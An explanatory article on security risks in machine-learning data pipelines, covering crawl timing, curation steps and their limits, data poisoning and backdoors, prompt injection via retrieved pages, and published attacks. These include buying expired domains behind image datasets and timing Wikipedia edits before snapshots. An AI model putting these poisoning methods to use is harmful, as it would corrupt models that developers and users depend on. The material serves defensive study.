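# Training data provenance and live data pipelines as a security risk in machine learning

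## What is a live data pipeline, and what can go wrong in one?

A live data pipeline continually collects new data and passes it, with little delay, to a machine learning model, either as training data or as reference text for the model's answers. The data may be web pages, news articles, social media posts or users' conversations with the model. The pipeline keeps the model current, but it also lets strangers influence the model, because much of the data comes from people the developer cannot vet.

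Training data provenance is the record of where a piece of training data came from, who could alter it, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. For a web page crawled an hour ago, the record may contain only an address and a time. Curation is the process of selecting, cleaning, deduplicating and rejecting data before a model uses it. It can take months for an old archive, but on a live feed it may have to be done in minutes.

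In an invented example, a regional news site reports at 09:00 on Tuesday 11 August 2026 that the tap water in the town of Aldmere is unsafe to drink. The report is false, and at 15:00 the editor replaces it with a correction at the same web address. Anyone who opens the page at 16:00 sees only the correction. An AI system that collected the page at noon collected the false report, and how serious that is depends on what the system did with the text.

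### How a model takes in text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers gather this text from a wide range of public sources and filter it with programs, because no staff could read it all.

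Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They also compared answers, and a second model learned from those comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. Unlike raw web text, the human-written material is small in quantity and high in quality, but developers may source it from many participants, which gives outsiders another way to tamper with the training data. This stage matters more than it used to because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

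Ordinary post-training ends before release. In online learning, the developer keeps updating the model while people use it, training on the data their use produces.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the text of those that match to the model along with the question. The model uses that text for that answer only. An engineer can therefore stop a bad document from affecting later answers by deleting it from the collection. Engineers can't remove a news story the model was trained on this way, because training spreads the story's effect across weights that the model also uses for everything else it has learned.

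### The monthly crawl

New data reaches a system by three main routes, and the slowest is the periodic crawl, an automated collection of web pages that is saved as a snapshot. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose free archives have long been widely used for pretraining, makes one about every month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 24 August 2026) reports a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages, collected between 7 and 20 August from 33.1 million registered domains. It included 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl reports that the November snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages. Anyone with a website can add content to this source, and so can anyone able to edit or comment on someone else's site.

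The timing of Common Crawl's visits to a page is hard to predict. In *Question about the process of crawling* (Kim, 2023), a thread on the project's mailing list, the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel said that revisits made up about 60% of recent captures. Their timing depends on a score for the address, the file type, the server's response, whether the page had changed before, and a random factor. Nagel had earlier said in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries* (Thompson, 2017) that a monthly crawl ideally fetches each address once. A snapshot therefore normally holds only the version of a page that was online when the crawler visited.

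The crawler is unlikely to capture the false version of the Aldmere report. Suppose the crawler fetches the article once, at a random moment in the 231 hours between its publication and the end of the crawl on 20 August. The false version was up for six of those hours, so the chance of capturing it is about 2.6%. The inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final training set, is even lower, because the crawler may never fetch the article and curation may remove it.

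If the August snapshot includes the false version, the editor's later correction does not change it. Common Crawl does not routinely clean up its old archives. Nagel told participants in Thompson's thread that the data in a three-year-old crawl full of duplicates "remains as it is". If September's crawl collects the corrected page, a developer who trains on both months will include both statements, while one who trains on August alone, even in 2027, will include only the false one. The time between when an item is published and when a system first uses it is the ingestion delay, which here ranges from days to years.

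Common Crawl runs a separate, more frequent crawl for news because, according to its *News Crawl* page, the monthly schedule is "not well-adapted" to developing events. Common Crawl's *News Dataset Available* (2016) announced the collection, with files released daily. In *Time of Crawling vs Time of Posting*, Nagel told Liu (2021) that the crawler follows news feeds, skips items dated more than 30 days back and returns to the busiest feeds every 90 minutes. Another participant warned that the collection is a sample, so no particular article is guaranteed to be in it. But if the Aldmere site has a busy feed on the crawler's list, the faster schedule raises the chance of capturing the false version from 2.6% to close to certain. The crawler will probably find the story by 10:30, and unless it fetches the article again after 15:00, the archive will hold only the false version.

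### The daily update

The second route is frequent weight updates. The developer collects fresh data, adjusts the weights, tests the result, releases it and starts again. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing new versions of a coding model as often as every five hours. Anyone who uses the model can add to data collected from its use, and anyone who publishes news or social media posts can add to data collected from those sources.

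Systems that learn this way existed before chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor industrial control systems for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on readings from the running plant because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who can imitate a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so the real attack later goes unnoticed.

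Now suppose that a model trains on the news every day, collecting pages at noon and going live with new weights at midnight. On Tuesday at noon it collects the false Aldmere report. The new version goes live nine hours *after* the correction, so the system may start repeating the claim when the site itself has already dropped it. Wednesday's collection contains the corrected page, and the model that goes live on Thursday has trained on both. It may well have the matter right by then, but there is no guarantee, since training on a correction adjusts the weights further without subtracting the earlier adjustment. (Whether one article among a day's thousands moves the weights enough to change any answer is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

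Whether a pipeline collects the false version depends largely on timing. A collection at 18:00 would have missed it, while one at a random hour of the day would have a one in four chance of including it. A pipeline that stores every item as soon as it appears will always collect it.

Repairing the model means either retraining it without the article from a copy of the weights saved before Tuesday, or attempting machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data. Vassilev and colleagues discuss unlearning partly as a way to honour requests to delete personal data. They distinguish exact methods, which retrain from scratch or from a saved copy, from approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights. Exact methods give stronger guarantees but need more computation.

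### The hourly index

The third route is retrieval, in which the system searches an index each time someone asks a question. New content can't appear in an answer until it is indexed, so the delay depends on how quickly the index is updated. Anyone whose pages the index covers can add content to it. Inside a company, this includes anyone who can add a file to the shared drive or send an email to a mailbox that the assistant searches.

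If the index refreshes at half past every hour, a user who asks about Aldmere's water can get the false answer from 09:30 until 15:30. The false answer is available for six hours, as it was on the page itself, but starts and ends thirty minutes later. The 15:30 refresh overwrites the entry, but it doesn't undo what people did with the answers they received, including posting them on pages that other crawlers will visit. It also doesn't correct copies of the story. A site that republished it at 11:00 has its own editor, and the index will keep serving that page until that editor corrects or removes it.

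So a pipeline that is more likely to ingest an error can also be quicker to remove it. The hourly index will almost certainly ingest the false report, but will drop it the same afternoon. The monthly crawl will most likely miss the report, but will keep it permanently if it does not. Daily training runs often enough to ingest a mistake that is online for only six hours, and offers no simple way to remove it afterwards. A retraction, in which a publisher or authors publicly withdraw a published paper, article or dataset, is a stronger act than the Aldmere correction, but it too changes only the original and leaves earlier copies as they were.

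### When somebody does it on purpose

The Aldmere report could have been an honest mistake. If somebody planted it so that a model would learn it, it was data poisoning, which means deliberately altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known case to 2006, when an attack targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. They classify attacks by what the attacker wants to damage.

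An attack on availability makes the whole model worse, until people cannot use it. In an early demonstration, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails, and a spam filter that trained on it began to block legitimate mail. These attacks lower the usual measures of accuracy, so a developer who watches those measures will normally notice.

An integrity attack makes the model produce what the attacker wants. It can affect only a handful of subjects and leave the model's other answers unchanged. For example, an attacker could plant the Aldmere story to make a model call the town's water unsafe. Few accuracy tests include a question about Aldmere, so most would miss the attack. Vassilev and colleagues call such targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

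A backdoor is narrower still, because the poisoned model shows the unwanted behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The attack is harder to carry out, since the attacker has to influence both the training data and the model's later input, but a tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that works.

An accidental error can have exactly the same effect on a model's weights as a planted one, but the sources behave differently. An honest editor takes a false claim down once they notice the mistake, whereas a saboteur leaves it up until a crawler has collected it, or repeats it on dozens of sites. A developer who bases a risk estimate on the ordinary rate of mistakes in the news will therefore set it too low.

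Manipulated retrieval differs from training data poisoning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Someone plants or alters a document so that a system will fetch it. Terminology is inconsistent. Researchers speak of "knowledge base poisoning", which Vassilev and colleagues list under indirect prompt injection, so a paper about "poisoned" documents may not concern training at all.

Prompt injection, in the strict sense, means instructions hidden in text that a model reads. It works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. If the Aldmere page contained only the false claim, an assistant that retrieved it would pass on bad information, but this would be an injection only if the page also contained a hidden line telling AI assistants to disregard the water company's own website. False claims and injections mostly need different defences, because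 fact-checking won't catch a hidden instruction on an accurate page, and a filter that strips out instructions will let a plainly written falsehood through. A single page can also do harm in several ways, such as misleading an assistant that retrieves it today and entering a snapshot next week.

### Questions for a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system and what they could do. For a live data pipeline, it has to cover at least these questions.

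1. Who can write to the source? At the Aldmere site it is the staff and anyone who obtains a password; on an open forum it is everybody. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of training data from control of the resources that a model reads while in use. The same person may have both.

2. When can they write? A claim that is up for six hours will probably escape a monthly crawl, and one that stays up throughout will be there whenever the crawler arrives. The opportunity does not close when the model is released, either. In documented incidents involving a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier, Vassilev and colleagues note, the attackers prepared their material after the initial release, counting on continuous updates.

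3. What do they know about the pipeline? The standard scale runs from white-box attackers, who know the training data and the model's design in full, to black-box attackers, who know little or nothing beyond what any user can see. In a live pipeline the collection schedule is worth knowing too. A fixed noon collection gives an attacker a deadline to aim at, while Common Crawl's random factor makes a precise aim harder.

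4. Can the developer undo the effect? For a search index, yes, by deleting the entry, provided that no copies remain elsewhere. For a public snapshot, only if everyone who downloaded it removes the page from their own copy. For weights, the developer has to return to an earlier version or retrain, and can choose the right version only with a record of which text went into which training run.

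## What checking is lost when data is used fresh?

Software can do most curation within seconds of a page's arrival, but a live pipeline loses the checks that take time: counting how often a text reappears, blocking sites with a bad record, having people read samples, and waiting for somebody to notice a mistake. Whether fresh data justifies this loss depends on how much the developer gains from it and how much false material the slower checks would have stopped.

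### What fresh data is worth

Training data ends at a cutoff date, usually months before the model's release. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cutoffs of many models by asking them 1,713 questions about news events and finding the date after which their answers became sharply worse. For Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, the last sharp drop came in December 2024. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, most of a year before its declared cutoff.

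Age also matters for ordinary web text. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small model on each year of three public web datasets and tested it on the other years. They measured how much higher its prediction error was than that of a model trained on the test year. This gap grew smoothly with the distance between the two years. It was larger when the training year came before the test year, as it does for every deployed model.

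Retraining from scratch each time would cost too much, so researchers have studied continual pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, giving the model one month at a time. The best recipe spent half of each month's training on new text and half on text from earlier months. On held-out web pages, it matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Without the older text, the model lost much of its performance on earlier years. The right mixture varied by subject, as older text helped with mathematics questions but hurt with PyTorch, a programming library that did not exist when the earliest snapshots were made.

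Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did the same with six released models, training them on pages crawled after their cutoffs and testing them on questions drawn from daily news. On questions about later events, the models gained an average of 0.043 in Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each answer category equally. Five of the six improved, the best by 0.09. Scores on older events also rose, by 0.027 on average, probably because most of each snapshot consists of repeat visits to known addresses. The gains were modest, but many individual answers changed. On true-or-false questions about later events, the most improved model went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%.

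For particular facts, retrieval can do much better. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-option questions that required combining several facts about events of 2024. Mistral-7B, a small model with an earlier cutoff, got 27.6% right unaided, barely better than guessing. Continual pretraining on Wikipedia's accounts of the events raised this to 32.0%, and retrieval from the same kind of material raised it to 65.4%. Training on question-and-answer pairs did best, at 81.3%, but this requires producing the pairs first. The models were small and old, so the exact gap may not carry over to current ones. However, *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) is consistent with this result, reporting that models do reasonably well on questions with stable answers and worse as the answers change faster.

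A developer might therefore use training for slow changes in language and subject matter, and retrieval for this week's facts. This keeps false news out of the weights, but the developer has the least time to check what enters the search index.

### The curation steps, in order

**Text extraction** comes first. A crawler stores a page as HTML, which mixes the article with menus, advertisements and cookie notices, and an extraction program is meant to keep only the main text. According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), some programs divide the page into blocks and filter them by length, share of links and proportion of common words. Others rely on simple rules about HTML tags. One popular program, trafilatura, is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, so the choice of program can determine whether a stranger's comment below the Aldmere report enters the dataset with it. Extraction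 needs only the page itself, so it can run immediately.

Language identification can also run on fresh data. A small classifier estimates which language a page is in, and the pipeline drops pages with a low score. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a public English dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which kept pages with an English score of at least 0.65. Smaller languages need more preparation. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more than 1,000 languages and set a separate threshold for each, based on the spread of scores in text already collected. Without further filtering, more than 90% of the pages a classifier labels as a small language can be in a closely related larger one.

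**Rule-based filters** measure features such as repeated lines, very short lines and the proportion of common words. They remove gibberish, menus and lists of keywords. The FineWeb team designed three rules of its own, which removed about 22% of the tokens left after earlier filtering. Rule-based filters work even on a page that is a minute old.

Somebody has to find a problem with a site before adding it to a blocklist of web addresses, so a site that went online last week probably won't be on one. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a dataset built from Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, reports that a blocklist of spam and adult sites removed 2.3 billion of 41.4 billion documents.

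**Deduplication** removes repeated text, which wastes computation and encourages a model to memorise. Exact copies are easy to find, and in *CuraWeb* their removal cut 184.9 billion documents to the 41.4 billion just mentioned. For near-copies, the FineWeb team used a method called MinHash. It represents each document by 112 numbers computed from its overlapping five-word sequences. If s is the similarity of two documents, meaning the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together, then any one of the numbers agrees with probability s. The program sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight agree in at least one group. The chance of that is

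1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which comes to 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. The program then keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates, chosen at random.

Deduplication can go wrong when an article is corrected. Suppose the editor at Aldmere changes one sentence, so that the false and corrected articles have a similarity of 0.9. If a dataset contains both, the program will almost certainly treat them as duplicates, and half the time it will keep the false one. Li and colleagues deduplicated within each month but not across months, partly because an updated page may differ from the old one in only a few key facts.

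A new page can be compared with older ones quickly, but counting its later copies requires waiting, and that count is informative. The FineWeb team at first deduplicated all 96 snapshots against one another, starting with the newest. In a 2013 snapshot, this left only the tenth of the text that had no near-copy in any later snapshot. Models trained on that tenth did worse than models trained on the removed text, and the researchers found that it contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and broken formatting. *FineWeb2* recorded the number of copies of each document. In most of the languages the team checked, their filters rejected an above-average share of both the documents with no copies and the most heavily copied ones. The team then repeated documents from the best range in between up to ten times in the training data.

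A page that is an hour old has had no time to be copied, so a live pipeline cannot use copying to separate text that will last from text that will be gone by next month. Copying is only a narrow signal of quality, though, because fifty sites can also republish a false story.

**Learned quality classifiers** score whole documents. The developer takes a small set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles, and trains a classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages. The score of a document x is, ideally,

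p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding x in the good set and in the web crawl. The pipeline keeps the documents with the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that the method improves models mostly by throwing out typical web noise. The text it keeps does not closely resemble the good set as a whole, and the scores appear to capture similarity in style or subject more than any deeper kind of quality. A false report in clean newspaper prose has little to fear from such a score.

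Classifiers are fast enough for live use. To select educational pages from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model grade 460,000 pages, trained a much smaller model on most of those grades, and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens. The scoring took 6,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, or 2.5 billion tokens an hour. But a classifier can learn only from text that already exists. Li and colleagues left the usual classifier out of their simulation because its training data came from all months, including months that a real pipeline would not yet have had. There is also some evidence that classifiers can miss large changes in the web. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text over FineWeb's educational selection and found a sharp rise after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while the average educational score barely moved. Such detectors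 make mistakes, but the frequency of four phrases typical of chatbots rose in the same way.

**Rewriting by a model** is a newer step in which a language model turns badly written pages into better training text. A developer who pays for the computation can do this immediately, and the price is falling. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports better results from a rewriting model with 1.7 billion weights than from REWIRE, an earlier method that used a model with 70 billion weights and cost up to 30 times as much.

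Rewriting does not verify anything, and it can introduce errors. *RePro* (2025) compares several rewriting methods on a web page about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. Some of the rewrites added loosely related material that was not on the page, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, while a rewriter with an explicit reward for faithfulness kept to the original and removed the advertisements. Rewritten text may still improve a model overall. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding REWIRE's text raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%. For the Aldmere report, however, a faithful rewriter would repeat the false claim in better prose. The training text would also no longer match the page word for word, which would make it harder to find after a correction.

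**Human audit** is the slowest step and the only one here in which someone might ask whether a page is true. Auditors of pretraining data mostly look for faults in the pipeline. Penedo and colleagues inspected *FineWeb2* text in more than 500 languages and noticed that many of the collections consisted almost entirely of the Bible and Wikipedia. A sample can easily reveal a fault that widespread, but it will probably miss a few planted pages. If a share p of the pages is false, a random sample of n pages contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one page in 10,000 is false, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including a false page, and the auditor still has to recognise it as false.

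### What a delay buys

Waiting helps mostly because other people find mistakes in the meantime. Let T be the time between the publication of a false item and its correction, and let d be the time between publication and the moment when the pipeline takes its copy. The share of false items that the pipeline takes in uncorrected is then P(T > d). If corrections arrive at random and at a constant rate, this share halves in every period of some length h, the half-life:

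P(T > d) = 2^(−d/h).

If the half-life of uncorrected false items is one day, 97% remain after a delay of one hour, 50% after one day, 12.5% after three days and less than 1% after a week. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has shown that a one-day half-life fits news in general, and scientific papers would need a far longer one. The example still shows why the first few days of delay help the most.

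The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that every false item is eventually corrected. If only a share c of false items is ever corrected, the uncorrected share is 1 − c + c·2^(−d/h). With c at one half, a three-day delay leaves 56% uncorrected instead of 12.5%, and even a much longer delay would not bring the figure below 50%. For planted claims, c may be lower still, because the people who plant them leave them up on purpose. A delay then helps only if outsiders expose the site and the developer hears of it.

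The delay in the formula ends when the pipeline last fetches the page, because later corrections do not reach a stored copy. Holding the Aldmere report for three days before training therefore does not help unless the pipeline fetches the page again. The same is true of datasets that take years to prepare. *CuraWeb* appeared in 2026, but its newest snapshots date from 2024, so it lacks any corrections that editors made to those pages in between. Slow curation gives a developer time to act on outside information, but the developer still has to update the dataset with it.

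### Machine-made pages in a real crawl

Deliberately false text tests how well the automatic steps work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that opponents of generative AI direct at web crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, answers each request with newly generated text or code containing deliberate errors. Crawler tarpits such as Nepenthes and Iocaine lead a crawler through an endless maze of meaningless pages.

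The researchers first collected web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of such material, and eight qualified. Three had left verified traces in the six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026, with 704 captures that contained 564 distinct documents. Of these documents, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a maze that a blogger had built, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five addresses had left nothing, for mundane reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another returned only "too many requests" notices. If each snapshot held about two billion pages, the 564 documents make up roughly one page in 20 million.

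That share is tiny, and it is weak evidence of how widely ordinary websites use the tools, because the tools' own developers ran all three sources. The total also omits another 4,353 distinct documents in the archive, which came from two sites belonging to the developer of Iocaine. The researchers excluded them because no Reddit post had disclosed those sites.

Captured data must still pass curation, so Zhang and colleagues ran the tools' output through public curation pipelines. For code they used the pipeline of StarCoder2, an open dataset and family of coding models. Code from Poison Fountain survived at a rate of 93.6%, against 95.0% for unfiltered code from the hosting site GitHub. Three people had examined a sample of the service's output for invented or misused programming functions, false statements and broken logic, and found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code documents.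 Among the documents that survived curation the figure was 65.2%, so the pipeline barely reduced the share with defects. Nearly all of the code was syntactically valid, which is the sort of thing the pipeline checks. StarCoder2 draws on code repositories rather than web pages, so the experiment shows what would happen if someone uploaded the code to a repository, not that anyone's training data contains it.

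For text, the result depended heavily on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines of three public datasets, C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, and measured the share of documents that remained after each.

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
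| Pages already in FineWeb | 79.6% | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

It would be easy to conclude from the first row that DCLM-baseline's pipeline is good at stopping poisoned text. But it also rejected almost all genuine documentation, and nearly 99% of the pages that had already passed FineWeb's filters. Most of the Poison Fountain text fell to a single formatting rule, which removed real documentation at an even higher rate. When the researchers applied DCLM-baseline's learned classifier on its own, 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. (The comparison with unfiltered pages in the table is also somewhat unfair to the real web, because only 28.1% of those pages were in English.)

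Few of the nonsense documents captured from most of the mazes survived FineWeb's pipeline, but 69.1% of those from the blogger's maze did. Zhang and colleagues also tested material from three published poisoning attacks, in which other researchers had shown that the poison changes a model's behaviour. The poisoned versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean originals.

To see whether any of this had reached a finished dataset, they searched the released version of FineWeb, which by then included snapshots up to June 2025. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze in two of those snapshots. They scanned more than 443 million documents from the two and found one of the 36 pages, with a capture time that matched the archive's record to the second. The page is gibberish about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language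 filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. The rebuilt pipeline had kept 3.0% of the maze's archived pages, so about one page in 36 was expected.

Zhang and colleagues show that several widely used filters barely respond to whether a document is correct. Their results concern public pipelines, and commercial developers' unpublished ones may well be better. They also trained no models on the material, so they did not measure whether it does any harm. Language models were not a good substitute for the human auditors either. Six models given the same instructions agreed with the auditors only weakly to moderately, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the three auditors scored 0.92 among themselves.

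### Does slower mean safer?

Taking more time to prepare data only partly helps developers catch falsehoods. Every pipeline that Zhang and colleagues tested was built slowly and carefully. For FineWeb alone, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to compare design choices, using about 80,000 hours of chip time. They judged each choice by how well the resulting models did on standard tests. This is a sensible way to find out whether a filter removes useless text, but it gives them no direct reason to prefer a filter that removes a well-written falsehood about Aldmere's water. A developer who spent six more months on the same steps would not catch that falsehood unless someone used the time to compare pages with later corrections.

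Old data also does harm without any attacker. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model whose data seemed to end in October 2023, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had adopted that value as its limit in February 2024. The model answered from older and less protective American standards, without warning that its information might be out of date. A recent crawl date does not guarantee recent text either. *DatedGPT* (2026) points out that a page crawled in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s. Some old datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a stranger who buys an expired domain can change what the next person downloads. An advantage of old data is that text from before late 2022 contains very little chatbot writing.

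The experiments on continual pretraining suggest that developers can wait before training on new data. Li and colleagues updated their models monthly, and Thomas and colleagues compared whole years. Öncel and colleagues trained on snapshots spanning about 16 months, and found that 6 billion strictly selected tokens worked as well as 40 billion from a looser selection. None of these studies tested the benefit of training on text that was hours old, and for facts that change that quickly, Yang and colleagues' results favour retrieval. A developer who trains on each day's news the same day misses most of the period in which corrections arrive, for a gain that these studies did not measure.

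## How can an outsider get text into a training set?

An outsider can change what a model learns without access to the developer's computers, by changing web content before somebody copies it. Most research on data poisoning assumed that attackers could do this and studied the effects of the poisoned data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker with little money and no inside knowledge could get poisoned content into a training set. They found two ways, one for datasets that are only lists of web addresses and one for public copies of web content made on a known schedule. Later work added a third, through the comment sections of ordinary websites.

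### Buying an address that a dataset already lists

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images themselves would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies of them can raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them. The new owner decides what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

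Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images from 2021, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010. Not all of these domains were for sale, and some cost far more per image than others. An attacker who bought the domains with the lowest price per image first could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Even a new dataset was exposed. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022 after nearly a year of collection, and on that day an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

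Expired domains are a risk only if people still download the images. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged every request for an image and answered it with "not found". They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images that they controlled, and if those images made up at least half of that address's requests to their domains. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

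The buyer of a domain can change the image but not the caption, which stays in the maintainer's list. The fixed caption gave little protection when Carlini and colleagues tested this in a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model mislabelled the target image in 60% of cases.

Researchers found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. They searched CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million images, for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only genuine match belonged to a domain dealer who was showing advertisements. They also inspected a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. These searches covered only two datasets and ended years ago, so they provide little evidence about what has happened since.

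Maintainers responded by publishing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, so a downloader can discard any image that has changed since the maintainer saw it. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, now come with hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

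The hash check also rejects harmless images, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A downloader that enforced the check would discard the other 1.8 million, presumably almost all of them harmless. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional for this reason, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no image hashes.

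Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in those checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. The objection is fair as a point about novelty, but datasets without the checks are still vulnerable. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of fully open language models, lists web addresses whose contents can change among the models' weaknesses. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, discusses expired domains and argues that securing web-scale datasets should become a priority.

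Expired domains can put software packages at risk as well as training data. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) describes this weakness in Maven Central, a package repository. Anyone who proves control of a domain can publish there under the matching name, so the buyer of an expired domain could release malicious new versions of packages that other programs download automatically.

### Editing a page shortly before the copy

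A hash shows that a file has not changed since the maintainer saw it, but it cannot detect false content that was already there. Wikipedia is an obvious concern because anyone can edit it and developers train on it heavily. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers normally download snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, publishes on a regular schedule.

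Suppose somebody edits the Wikipedia article on Aldmere to say that its tap water is unsafe, and a volunteer undoes the edit an hour later. In 2022 Wikimedia copied the English edition twice a month. A month has about 720 hours, so an edit made at a random moment and visible for one hour had about a 2 in 720, or 0.3%, chance of being copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that volunteers undo half of bad edits within about five minutes.

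An attacker is more likely to succeed if they can predict when an article will be copied. Making a short-lived change just before a scheduled copy is called frontrunning. The change stays in the copy even if someone restores the live article a few minutes later.

Wikimedia's software worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article to within about an hour. An edit could then fail in two ways, by coming after the copy or by coming so early that a volunteer undid it first. The chance of success is therefore

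P(edit comes before the copy) × P(edit is still there when the copy is made).

They estimated the second factor from 18 months of editing history, in which 32% of reversals took more than an hour. With edits timed to best balance the risks of being too early and too late, the average chance of success across the English Wikipedia was 6.5%.

This estimate is conservative about timing. The researchers knew only a range for when each article was copied, and they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the range began and would have lasted until it ended. But the estimate ignores the limits and blocks that Wikipedia imposes on people who make many bad edits, so the 6.5% is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that somebody could corrupt. The researchers edited nothing themselves, so nobody tested the prediction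 on a real snapshot.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues had suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors had corrected it. Wikimedia has since changed the system, apparently for other reasons. It dropped the mid-month copy in January 2026 and began publishing files from a new process, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public work tracker. The task describes the new files as more stable and does not mention poisoning.

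An attacker now has one copy a month to target, and the measurements from 2022 may not describe the new process. However, Wikimedia still uses the old system to produce one file of current articles that some users depend on. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that the new files also come with SHA-256 hashes. A developer can use these to confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published, but not to detect vandalism that was already in the published file.

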